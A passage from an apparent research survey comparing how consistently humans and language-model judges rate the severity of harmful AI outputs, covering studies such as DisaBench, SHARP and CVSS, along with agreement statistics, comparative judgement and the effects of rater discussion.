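| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89% | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Raters agreed far more on Pixtral Large's outputs than on GPT-5's when agreement was measured by α, but less when it was measured by AC2 or exact agreement. Most disagreements about GPT-5 and the Claude models were between neighbouring levels, which AC2 counts as partial agreement. But 87% of GPT-5's scores were 1s or 2s, so a gap of one level is about as large as the typical difference between two of its outputs. A second rater would usually give a GPT-5 output a similar score but might rank the outputs quite differently.

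The treatment of refusals may also have affected these figures. Raters flagged outputs in which a model declined to answer, and the researchers' charts of disagreement show these refusals as a separate level, 0. The exact-agreement figures seem to count them separately too. Since 89% of the scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 1s, raters using five levels would have matched about 80% of the time even if they had assigned scores at random in the same proportions. The reported 64% is hard to explain unless a refusal and a harmless answer counted as different scores.

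If α used the same six levels, it partly measures whether raters agreed on what counts as a refusal. That would tend to raise α for GPT-4o, which received "refusal" in 63% of its ratings. It would lower α for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where over half the disagreements were between a refusal and a harmless answer. This effect might explain why the two papers report different values of α for each model (0.53 and 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.82 and 0.94 for GPT-4o).

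### Prompts, outputs and imagined harms

The raters in *DisaBench* judged both prompts and outputs, and they agreed more about the prompts. They worked from written guidelines and had much in common. All had personal experience of disability and expertise in areas such as red teaming or accessibility, and some co-wrote the paper.

All four raters scored each of 175 prompts for overall harmfulness from 1 to 5. They also rated severity as mild, moderate or severe in three respects: how soon someone would have to respond, the legal consequences, and the harm to the person. Agreement was lower on the three severity ratings (α between 0.43 and 0.56) than on overall harmfulness (α = 0.63), so breaking severity into parts didn't produce close agreement.

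The researchers did not combine the three parts, because dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences and denying someone the vote may pose no immediate physical danger. This avoids an arbitrary formula but leaves the study without an overall severity ranking. A team that needs one would have to decide how much each part counts.

Raters labelled the outputs only as harmful or safe. Three models answered each prompt, and two raters labelled each of the 525 outputs. Cohen's κ averaged 0.31. Both raters called 67 outputs harmful and they disagreed on 143, so they agreed on only about a third of the outputs that at least one called harmful. A fifth rater, who had red-teaming expertise but no personal experience of disability, settled the disputes and called 57 of the 143 harmful. The share of harmful outputs was 17.5% among the undisputed outputs and 23.6% among all 525.

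Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping. It was lowest for pity or glorification (κ = 0.09) and for erasure (ignoring a disability where it is relevant, κ = 0.18). The paper attributes the low agreement to real disagreement among disabled people, and rules out vague guidelines because the same rubric produced agreement on other harms. But a rubric can be clear about physical harm, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan, and still be unclear about pity. The two categories also contained only 33 and 30 outputs, so their κ values are imprecise.

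A prompt's harm rating also correlated only weakly (0.11) with whether the answer was harmful. Prompts with an average rating of 5.0 produced harmful answers 17% of the time, compared with 51% for prompts rated 3.8. Models may have learned to handle the most obviously offensive requests. Questions about disability terminology had an average rating of only 1.6, yet 18.8% of the answers were harmful. Agreement about prompts, whether in DisaBench or in Li and colleagues' study of requests, therefore doesn't show that raters would agree about harmful answers.

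Raters may agree even less when they have to imagine the harm. In the 2024 study of Farsight, the tool that helps developers anticipate harms, the average weighted κ between raters was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood, both barely better than chance. Like Li and colleagues' raters, the Farsight raters may have imagined different things, because they were judging descriptions of what an application might do rather than a recorded output, which would have given everyone the same text.

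### Categories and individual cases

The DisaBench raters agreed only moderately about individual prompts, but their rankings of the 12 harm categories correlated at 0.99. This means the rankings differed by only one or two swaps of neighbouring categories.

The paper also reports that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own experience of disability, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical rankings. Personal experience can't have changed the order much, though it might have raised the scores for certain categories without moving them more than a place.

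Averaging can produce a high category correlation from modest agreement about cases. Suppose half the variation in each rater's scores comes from differences between categories that everyone recognises, and the other half from that rater's own reactions to individual prompts. Two raters' scores for individual prompts would correlate at 0.50. With 15 prompts in each category, about the average in DisaBench, the personal half shrinks to a fifteenth of its size when each rater's scores are averaged. The correlation between category averages would then be

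0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/15) = 0.94

Within any one category, however, the two raters' scores would be unrelated. They could agree almost perfectly that erasure is worse than poor service, but not agree at all on which of two cases of erasure is worse.

Which figure matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing which type of harm to work on could use the severity ranking of harm categories, but one who has time to repair only three of ten recorded failures needs agreement on how severe the individual failures are.

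### Ordering three outputs for each prompt

*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a severity ranking without shared criteria. Seventeen pairs of graduate students ran prompts through three small language models and ordered the three outputs from least to most harmful. They marked harmless outputs 0 and ranked the others, with no ties allowed. After cleaning, the data covered 984 prompts.

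The students received a list of five types of harm: discriminatory language, offensive content, promotion of harmful acts, invasion of privacy, and encouragement of behaviour such as bullying. Their instructions were to apply these criteria "in any way that you feel is relevant", with no rule for deciding whether, for example, a slur was worse than a disclosed address. The instructions excluded factual errors, so a student couldn't count an answer as harmful just because it gave the wrong dose of a drug, even one ten times too high.

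However, the students didn't work independently. Partners could agree on every ranking, or discuss the first several outputs to decide how to apply the list. Their course grade also depended on how well a sample of their rankings matched those of two graders, so they had a reason to guess what the graders would think. Each pair submitted one set of rankings for its own 60 prompts, so agreement between two students can't be measured from the data.

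Two of the researchers, acting as experts, ranked the outputs for 85 of the prompts. Three larger language models did the same task using the same list of harms. Atil and colleagues compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap, with these results for the 85 prompts.

| Judges compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 |
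| Students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.67 |
| Students and experts | 0.66 |
| Students and GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| Experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 |
| Students and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 |
| Experts and GPT-4o | 0.50 |
| Experts and Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 |

Across all 984 prompts, overlap with the students was 0.53 for Llama, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Claude. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first changed these figures by at most 0.02. The researchers describe the models' agreement with people as low to moderate.

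### The chance level of overlap

An overlap of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 is weaker agreement than it may seem, because two people who order three outputs at random already overlap a great deal. Three outputs have only six possible orders, and any two of those orders have all three outputs in common by the third place. The researchers set p close to 1 so that each place would count about equally, which makes the measure roughly the average of the overlaps in the first place, the first two places and all three.

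| Other judge's order | Overlap in top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |

The mean of the six averages is 2/3, so random orders would score 0.67 on average, while completely opposite orders would score 0.50. The paper gives an example of opposite orders for a prompt about robbing someone in the street. Llama ranked the output that only described a suitable setting as the most harmful, while the students, GPT-4o and Claude ranked it as the least harmful.

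On this reading, neither the experts nor any of the models agreed with the students more than would be expected by chance across the 984 prompts. But the experts' overlap with Llama was 0.44, which is below the lowest score that two complete orders can have, so the reading can't be quite right and something else must have lowered the figures.

The weights could be part of the explanation. If p is 0.9 and the sum in the original formula stops after three places, even identical orders score only 0.27. If the sum continues, with complete overlap assumed after the third place, opposite orders score 0.86. Neither version fits the published range, so the researchers presumably rescaled the weights, but "close to 1" is too vague to determine how.

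Harmless outputs probably matter more. The students labelled one model's outputs harmful only 49% of the time, so at least one output must have received a 0 for more than half the prompts. Suppose a student considers all three outputs harmful and orders them A, B, C, while a model labels only A harmful. If harmless outputs are left out of the list, the overlaps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, for an average of 0.61. That is lower than two random complete orders would score on average, even though the student's and model's rankings don't conflict. If the model labelled nothing harmful, the overlap would be 0.

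The published figures therefore mix disagreement about which outputs are harmful with disagreement about which are worse. They don't establish either that the judges agreed moderately or that they did no better than chance. Anyone with the data could find a suitable baseline by shuffling each judge's labels among the three outputs and recalculating the overlap. It would also help to report how often two judges agreed on which output was worse, counting only outputs that both ranked as harmful.

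Comparisons between values in the table are safer than the absolute values because the same method produced them all. The paper's claim that the students matched the experts better than they matched the models is true for GPT-4o and Llama. The students' overlap with Claude (0.67) was slightly higher than with the experts (0.66), but with only 85 prompts, that difference is too small to establish which was closer.

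### Agreement among model judges

Language models can judge thousands of outputs, so studies of model judges have much more data than most studies of human judges. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had 11 models answer 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged all 9,911 outputs without being told which model had written them.

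The guidance was a structured rubric covering bias, fairness, ethics and epistemic reliability (how sound the output's claims are). For each area, the judges answered set questions and gave scores, and fixed formulas combined the answers. For example, the intensity of the harm made up 65% of the basic bias score and the number of groups affected made up 35%. The researchers had set these weights in advance, so the judges didn't have to decide how much each factor should matter.

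The researchers compared how each pair of judges ordered the prompts, separately for each model and each area of harm. Average Kendall's τ ranged from 0.46 to 0.70, which means that, ignoring ties, two judges would put between 73% and 85% of pairs of outputs in the same order.

| Area of harm | Claude and Gemini | Claude and GPT-5.1 | Gemini and GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
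| Fairness | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Ethics | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Epistemic reliability | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

Claude and Gemini were the pair of models that agreed most in three of the areas, but Claude and GPT-5.1 agreed most on epistemic reliability. Two judges that rank bias similarly may therefore rank unsound claims differently.

Judges that gave similar scores didn't necessarily rank the outputs in a similar order either. The judges' scores were closest together for ethics, where they differed from their average by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but τ was no higher for ethics than for bias. Most ethics scores were low, and judges that score nearly everything close to 0 will have similar scores however they order the outputs.

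The judges' ranking of whole models was much more stable. Abhishek and colleagues ranked the 11 models by their worst 5% of outputs, then removed one judge at a time. Removing GPT-5.1 left the ranking unchanged. Removing either of the other two judges gave a τ of 0.89 with the original ranking, meaning only three of the 55 pairs of models changed order. This test is lenient because the rankings being compared always shared two judges. The models also differed widely, with the highest risk score about five times the lowest.

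Averaging again explains much of the difference. When the researchers treated each prompt as a judge of the 11 models, Kendall's W was only 0.181, which means that the rankings from two prompts had an average correlation of about 0.18. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 901 such prompts would have a reliability above 0.99, so the overall ranking of models can be stable even when individual judgements vary greatly.

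Smaller models agreed less in *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026), which used five models to judge 2,849 answers to medical questions. The judges scored each answer separately for seven types of harm, such as false information, psychological harm and loss of privacy. For each type, they received a definition, three example questions and four labelled score bands.

The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.23 to 0.53. Each correlation combined the scores for all seven types of harm, so it also reflects easily seen differences between types. Judges could agree that scores should be higher for false information (average 0.17) than for privacy (average 0.01) without agreeing about which answers were worse. The correlations may have been lower within a single type.

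Gemma3-27B was the strictest judge, with an average score more than twice that of Ministral-14B, the most lenient. Even so, their scores had the highest correlation of any pair, and they ranked the answers in relatively similar orders. Ministral-14B had also written the answers, which may be one reason it gave them low scores.

Other judges seemed to apply different standards. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored false information at 0.40 times the panel's average, but psychological and economic harm at about 1.5 times the average. Nemotron-30B scored false information at 1.39 times the average. The correlation between these two judges was 0.23, the lowest in the study. If an answer gave ten times the correct dose of a drug, Nemotron would probably score the error itself more severely than Qwen would, while Qwen might give more weight to the resulting distress or expense.

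These preferences were fairly stable. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa ranked the seven types of harm by each judge's average score, and each judge's ranking was similar from one set of medical questions to another (τ between 0.62 and 1.00). They also cite Nasser (2026), who found that model judges agreed very little with each other (α = 0.042), although each judge's scores were consistent.

### Whether models agree more with one another than with people

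Only Atil and colleagues' study allows a direct comparison of how much model judges agree with one another and how much they agree with people. Across all 984 prompts, the models' overlap was 0.70 to 0.79 with one another and 0.53 to 0.60 with the students. The gap supports the idea that models share a view of harm that differs from people's, but at least two features of the study could also have contributed to it.

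The student rankings came from 17 pairs, who may have used 17 different standards. Each model applied whatever standard it had across all prompts. A model that matched some pairs very well would still have a lower average overlap with the students if it matched other pairs badly. This mixture of student standards doesn't lower the overlap between two models.

The models also rated fewer outputs as harmful than the students did. Two models that both give an output a 0 agree on it regardless of how they rank the harmful outputs, so some of the models' similarity may come from shared leniency. Atil and colleagues warn that this leniency might cause automated moderation to underestimate harm. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones might match people better or worse.

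High agreement between models wouldn't show that their judgements are correct. DisaBench provides an example, although it tested two automated classifiers that flag harmful text, not language models that rank severity. Of the outputs that annotators had labelled harmful, one classifier flagged 1% and the other flagged 2%, so the two agreed on at least 97% of these outputs while being wrong about them. Both missed every harmful output outside the category of stereotyping.

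Model judges can make the same mistakes because they learned from similar text or because their developers trained them to treat similar things as harmful. Three judges that overlook the same harms provide little more protection than one. A team that replaced a divided panel of people with a unanimous panel of models might get more consistent ratings but miss harms that only some of the people had noticed.

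Human raters can also be wrong. The students were studying language technology, not medicine or abuse, and the DisaBench annotators often disagreed despite their personal experience. Agreement with human raters is useful evidence about a model judge only if those raters can recognise the harm in question. Neither SHARP nor No-Harm-Jury compared its model judges with human raters, so their results concern only consistency.

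### Why the results differ so widely

The studies differ in what raters judged, what guidance they received and how agreement was measured. The psychiatrists whom Jafari and colleagues trained to score mental-health responses are a useful comparison.

| Study | Cases judged | Guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farsight | Descriptions of possible harms | Four-point agreement scale | Weighted κ 0.09 |
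| Jafari and colleagues | AI responses about mental health | Full rubric and a 90-minute session | Intraclass correlation 0.19 |
| DisaBench, prompts | Prompts about disability | Rubric | α 0.43–0.56 |
| DisaBench, outputs | Answers to those prompts | Rubric | κ 0.31, harmful or safe |
| Van Doren and Ford | Outputs of four models | One line for each level | α 0.80 |
| Ford and colleagues | Outputs of eight models, one model at a time | One line for each level | α 0.28–0.94 |
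| Atil and colleagues | Three outputs for each prompt | List of harm types | Overlap 0.66, students and experts |
| Abhishek and colleagues | Outputs about social issues, judged by models | Structured rubric | τ 0.46–0.70 |
| Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa | Medical answers, judged by models | Definitions, examples and score bands | r 0.23–0.53 |

Raters with more guidance didn't agree more. The psychiatrists had the most preparation and one of the lowest agreement figures, while Van Doren and Ford's raters had one line of guidance for each severity level and reached 0.80. Rubrics may still help, because organisers may write longer ones for subjects they already know to be difficult, and the psychiatrists might have agreed even less without one.

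Differences in how widely the outputs varied in severity probably explain part of the spread in agreement. The outputs in Van Doren and Ford's study ranged from plain refusals to instructions for serious crimes, so many comparisons were easy. The best evidence comes from the newer models in Ford and colleagues' study, where the same 12 people scored outputs for the same prompts on the same scale, and α was 0.91 for Qwen Omni but 0.28 for GPT-5. Neither the guidance nor the choice of raters can account for that difference.

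Even this comparison has more than one explanation. Scores for Qwen Omni were more spread out, with 27% at level 3 or above, compared with 13% for GPT-5. Raters also recorded a plain refusal in 40% of their ratings of Qwen Omni but only 0.4% of those for GPT-5. A refusal is easy to score, whereas an answer that engages with a dangerous request but leaves out the worst details may be ambiguous. Ford and colleagues favour ambiguity as the explanation, but the difference in spread could produce the same pattern, and both may have contributed.

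The mix of harm types could raise or lower agreement. Raters given a varied set must compare unlike harms, such as a slur and a leaked address, which they may weigh differently. But a varied set may also include more extreme contrasts, which are easier to judge. The two studies of model judges largely avoided comparisons between unlike harms by scoring each type separately. No-Harm-Jury then combined the scores with fixed weights, including 0.25 for false information and 0.10 for privacy. If an overdose scored 0.8 for false information and a disclosed address scored 0.8 for privacy, with nothing else scored, the overdose would rank higher because of the researchers' weights, regardless of the judges' own standards.

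An agreement figure can depend as much on the choice of statistic as on the raters. The same scores for GPT-5's outputs give an α of 0.28 and an AC2 of 0.93. The 0.31 for DisaBench outputs is for yes-or-no labels, and the agreement expected by chance is unknown for the 0.66 between Atil and colleagues' students and experts. Sorting the table by these figures would therefore not rank the studies by how well their raters agreed.

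None of these studies isolates the effect of range, harm type, guidance or statistic, because several of these factors change at once from one study to the next. To measure the effect of shared criteria, researchers would have to give the same outputs to comparable groups of raters and change only the guidance.

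## Comparisons of judging with and without criteria or discussion

### Changing only the guidance

Two experiments on hate speech come close to isolating the effect of shared criteria. Both randomly assigned people to groups, gave every group the same posts, and varied the guidance.

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), Ross, Rist and colleagues had 56 people judge 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis. They showed 25 people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and gave the other 31 no definition. Everyone said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a six-point scale. The offensiveness question is the closest of the three to a severity rating. Agreement (Krippendorff's α) ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the questions and groups, and the definition did not consistently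 raise it.

People who read the definition wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group. They also gave the same answer about banning as about hate speech 96% of the time, perhaps because Twitter's definition is also its rule for what to ban. A definition can therefore change a group's answers without making its members agree more.

It had little effect on how the groups ordered the tweets. The share of people who called each tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 between the two groups. That is about what the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for two groups with the same standard. If single-rater reliability is between 0.18 and 0.29, the averages of two groups of 28 people should correlate at 0.86 to 0.92.

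In the earlier experiment by Röttger and colleagues, raters given a short definition also did no better than raters relying on personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Those given the definition were probably still applying their own views.

Detailed guidelines had a much larger effect. Two people in the short-definition group gave a post different labels 27.5% of the time, compared with 6.3% in the guidelines group. Both groups answered the same question, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", so the guidelines seem to have removed about three-quarters of the disagreement. The reduction might be smaller for severity rankings, because a rubric for ranking 16 unlike harms has to settle 120 comparisons rather than the single boundary between hate speech and other posts.

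*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) reports high agreement among raters who used a rubric but mentions no comparison group. It examines security threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which AI agents use to make payments. Eight raters practised on two examples, then answered 21 narrow questions about each threat, and a formula converted their answers into a severity band. Two raters' answers led to the same band 92% of the time, without correction for chance agreement. The raters did not choose the bands themselves, so two raters could disagree on several questions and still end up with the same band.

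### Disagreement under a detailed standard

Software security has a much older severity standard, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, a rater answers eight questions about a vulnerability, such as whether an attack requires a user to do anything. A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical". Three documents explain the questions and work through examples.

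Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently people apply CVSS. In an online survey, 196 CVSS users each scored four of eight cases. The study focused on questions and vulnerabilities that experienced users said cause arguments, so the results describe common but difficult cases. Agreement on easier ones is probably higher.

Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient to measure agreement among raters. It compares the spread of their answers with the spread expected if they had chosen at random. A value of 0 means the answers were as scattered as random ones, and 1 means everyone gave the same answer.

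| Question | Case | Most common answer | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the attack come from? | Flaw in Google Chrome | The network, about 70% | 0.33 |
| | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | The local machine, about 60% | 0.21 |
| | Interception of a connection | The network, about 60% | 0.75 |
| Does a user have to act? | Malicious link | Yes, 76% | 0.25 |
| | Malicious code stored on a web page | Yes, 58% | 0.02 |
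| Does the attack affect anything beyond the vulnerable component? | Five cases | No, about 60% | 0.04–0.08 |

Measured agreement was much higher for intercepted connections than for the other cases, mostly because Finn's coefficient counts neighbouring answers as close. Nearly 30% of raters said the attack came from an adjacent network, which CVSS places next to "network" on its scale, so the coefficient was high even though many raters chose different answers.

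Raters disagreed about code stored on a web page because they differed on whether visiting the page counts as an action. According to the CVSS documents, it does, but many raters didn't know this or disagreed. One participant said of the last question in the table, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." About 60% of raters answered no to that question in all five cases, although the correct answer is yes for two of them.

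Raters can share a written standard only if they read it, and about 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never read the CVSS documents. Over half rated their own knowledge of the documents as basic or none. People who consulted the documents while scoring gave more correct answers, as did those who did well on a short test of the contents. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference. Together, the personal factors explained only 12% of the variation in correctness, and Wunder and colleagues mainly blamed unclear questions and scattered guidance.

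Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their cases again, and 68% of these participants put at least one case in a different severity band. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band, 27 going up and 24 going down. This near-even split suggests that participants hadn't become stricter or more lenient overall. Some of the disagreement between raters is therefore probably due to inconsistency within each rater, which agreeing on values wouldn't remove.

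Raters can also work backwards from a conclusion. One participant picked an answer arbitrarily to force a low score for a weakness that seemed minor. The score would look as if it were based on the CVSS criteria but would reflect the participant's own sense of severity.

Nobody scored the same cases without CVSS, so these results don't show that it is useless. Participants also worked alone, whereas in their jobs about ten people on average take part in an assessment. Consistency may be easier within one organisation. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026), which compares CVSS scores from different issuers, found that the software company Oracle scored consistently across many comparable cases.

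### Comparative judgement in schools

Research on school marking seems to point the other way, because judges without a written rubric have produced very reliable rankings. In comparative judgement, the education researchers' version of paired comparison, a judge reads two essays and says which is better. Analysts usually convert the answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. If essays A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

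P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

An essay that is one point ahead wins 73% of comparisons, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%.

*Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 when 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays this way. According to *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022), Pollitt claimed the method is more reliable than marking with a rubric. Supporters argue that it suits qualities that are hard to break into parts. Severity may be one of them, since DisaBench's three severity ratings for each prompt did not yield an overall ranking.

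The usual coefficient in this research is scale separation reliability:

Reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.8, reliability is 0.80. This is a pooled figure, so it doesn't show how often two judges would choose the same essay.

The reliability of comparative judgement depends heavily on how many comparisons each item appears in. In a meta-analysis of 49 assessments, Verhavert and colleagues found that each item has to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90 (described in Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025, *Comparative judgement as a research tool*). Since each comparison covers two items, ranking 200 failure cases would take 1,000 to 1,400 comparisons for 0.70 and 2,600 to 3,700 for 0.90.

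Kinnear and colleagues analysed 101 datasets from several fields and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also found that scale separation reliability is a reasonable substitute for inter-rater reliability if researchers require at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. But they use "inter-rater reliability" to mean split-half reliability, which is also a pooled figure.

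### The effect of adaptive pairing

Another problem with Whitehouse and Pollitt's figure of 0.97 is that it may be inflated by their method, adaptive comparative judgement, in which software pairs essays that seem close in quality according to earlier comparisons. In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the coefficient. They obtained values above 0.8 even from random data.

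A likely reason is that later comparisons rarely correct early luck. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by chance is then compared mostly with other early winners, so few later comparisons can show that it is no better than the early losers. The scores spread out, and the formula treats the spread as real differences in quality. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which is sympathetic to the method, acknowledges that researchers found a problem with the adaptive part of the algorithm.

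Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, describe the same pattern in 150 English essays from a national school exam. Each essay received about 14 judgements with adaptive pairing and 13 with random pairing. Reported reliability was 0.97 for adaptive pairing and 0.72 for random pairing, but the scores from random pairing better predicted pupils' results in other English assessments. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.72 from 13 judgements implies about 0.16 for a single judgement.

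Seventeen other examiners had marked all the same essays with a mark scheme, which allows a comparison of judging with and without one. For each pair in the random exercise, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that one of these examiners had given the two essays and counted the higher mark as a win. Scores built from these artificial comparisons predicted pupils' other results about as well as scores from the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that comparative judgement works well because it collects many judgements and analyses them statistically, not because the judgements themselves are better. Its practical advantage is speed, since comparing two essays took 3.5 minutes and marking one took an estimated 7.

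However, the judges in the comparison exercises were experienced markers of that exam paper, so they probably already knew what the mark scheme rewarded. Most comparative judgement exercises also include some training in what to look for, and Whitehouse and Pollitt found that judges need to be teaching at the level they are judging. These judges shared criteria even without a rubric, unlike a nurse and a caseworker ranking AI failures. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* also warns that scale separation reliability may be too high when judges have different standards.

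### Arbitration and expert panels

Organisers can also let raters learn from each other's reasons or answers. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes a red-teaming method that does this when two annotators strongly disagree. In 8,360 conversations, testers tried to make a language model break a content rule. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken" and explained their ratings. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third annotator acted as arbitrator, reading the conversation and both explanations before giving a rating and reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

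These ratings concern whether the model broke a rule, but organisers could use the same procedure for severity. They would have to decide how large a disagreement requires an arbitrator. Under the STAR rule, a one-point difference doesn't trigger arbitration, even when one annotator decides that the model probably broke a rule and the other decides that it probably didn't.

The explanations can help organisers decide which disagreements to settle with clearer criteria. Some annotators had interpreted the instructions differently, for example on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes breaks a rule, which a sentence in the guidelines could settle.

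Other disagreements were related to annotators' backgrounds. When testers targeted a demographic group, annotators from that group judged that the model broke the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for other annotators. Weidinger and colleagues consider this difference informative, and they matched annotators and arbitrators to the targeted group where possible.

Arbitrators usually weighed both explanations instead of simply siding with one annotator. To find out whether reading the explanations changed the arbitrators' ratings, researchers would need to compare those ratings with ones from third annotators who saw only the conversation.

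The expert survey of 24 AI risks, mentioned earlier for its severity scale, used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an online summary of the survey, the experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at each level of the scale.

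The summary reports that the experts agreed most about which industries were very vulnerable or hardly vulnerable, and less about those in between. It doesn't describe the feedback they saw or whether their views converged. Readers would need the experts' first answers to know how much of the agreement, if any, came from seeing the group's views.

### Why discussion weakens agreement as evidence

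Agreement between people who judged separately is useful evidence because each of them could have made a different mistake. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of correctly identifying which of two wrong doses is more dangerous. If they answer independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.93

If the second and third raters just copy the first, they will also agree, but the probability that they are right is still only 70%.

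Discussion usually has a weaker influence than copying, but it can still lead raters to make the same mistakes. If the errors of k raters have an average correlation of c, averaging their ratings reduces error only as much as averaging a smaller number of independent raters would:

Equivalent number of independent raters = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent raters. An agreement statistic would probably be higher after raters discuss their judgments than before, even though they then provide less independent evidence.

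Discussion can improve a ranking. If a nurse points out that a dose is ten times too high, raters who missed the error can correct their rankings. But a confident speaker could also persuade everyone to accept a mistake, and the agreement statistic would rise in both cases.

Organisers can preserve the independent evidence by recording each person's ranking before any discussion and reporting agreement before and after it. They can then have the raters rank new cases separately to see whether the discussion gave them a standard they can apply on their own. It may not have, since the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still agreed poorly after their training.

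### Whether criteria only impose one view

Critics can object that written criteria produce agreement only by imposing one contestable view. The people who followed Röttger and colleagues' guidelines may have disagreed about hate speech as much as everyone else. They agreed on the labels because they were applying the researchers' view. Different guidelines might have produced just as much agreement on different labels.

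Results can depend heavily on which standard an organisation adopts. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared CVSS with three other systems for prioritising software vulnerabilities and found almost no agreement beyond chance (κ between −0.01 and 0.01). This is partly because two of the other systems estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability, not how severe it is. Even so, two companies that consistently apply different systems could repair the same faults in very different orders.

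Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one view risks disregarding minority beliefs, especially if marginalised people have no part in the choice. They reply that written guidelines make the view visible, so people can examine and challenge it. Raters without guidelines also apply contestable views, but readers of the results can't see what those views are.

The MIT survey's examples of catastrophic harm include more than a million deaths and more than $100 billion in damage. If those two thresholds are equally severe, each death counts the same as $100,000 of damage. Because the thresholds are written down, anyone who thinks that figure is far too low can say so and propose a different threshold. An expert rating harms without a written scale might make a similar trade-off without anyone knowing.

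This reply depends on organisers publishing their criteria, which they don't always do. Weidinger and colleagues did not disclose the specific rules in the content policy they tested. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's 300 pages of guidelines for moderators became public only when a whistleblower leaked them in 2021. The reply also depends on raters following the criteria. The CVSS user who chose an answer to force a low score was using a public standard, but reading it would not have revealed the view that determined the score.

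## How the ranking method changes a red-team or evaluation report

A published severity list usually shows a single ranking and omits each rater's own. To produce it, organisers choose the cases, combine the raters' rankings, decide how many cases to feature and describe the result. Any of these steps can change the list or hide disagreement between raters.

The six failure cases from the earlier example show how this happens. Three raters ranked them as follows, with the most severe first.

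| Rater | Order | Top three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E, F | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, D, C, F, E | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, E, B, F, D | A, C, E |

Kendall's W is 0.67, and a report that pooled the rankings would list A, B and C as the worst failures. Only A is in every rater's top three. Rater 2 considered D worse than C, and rater 3 considered E worse than B, but the pooled list would not show either disagreement.

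### Choosing the cases

Testers often find several versions of the same failure, especially when software generates the attacks. These near-copies can change the order of other cases. When organisers add up the ranks, D (13) comes ahead of E (14). If the list had contained three versions of B, and each rater had placed them side by side, the sums would be 19 for D and 18 for E. E would move ahead even though no rater had changed their mind about either case. Rater 3 placed B between E and D, so each extra copy pushes D, but not E, further down that rater's list.

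Merging near-duplicates before the ranking prevents this, but someone has to decide which outputs count as the same failure. For example, two outputs that give wrong doses of the same drug could count as one case or two.

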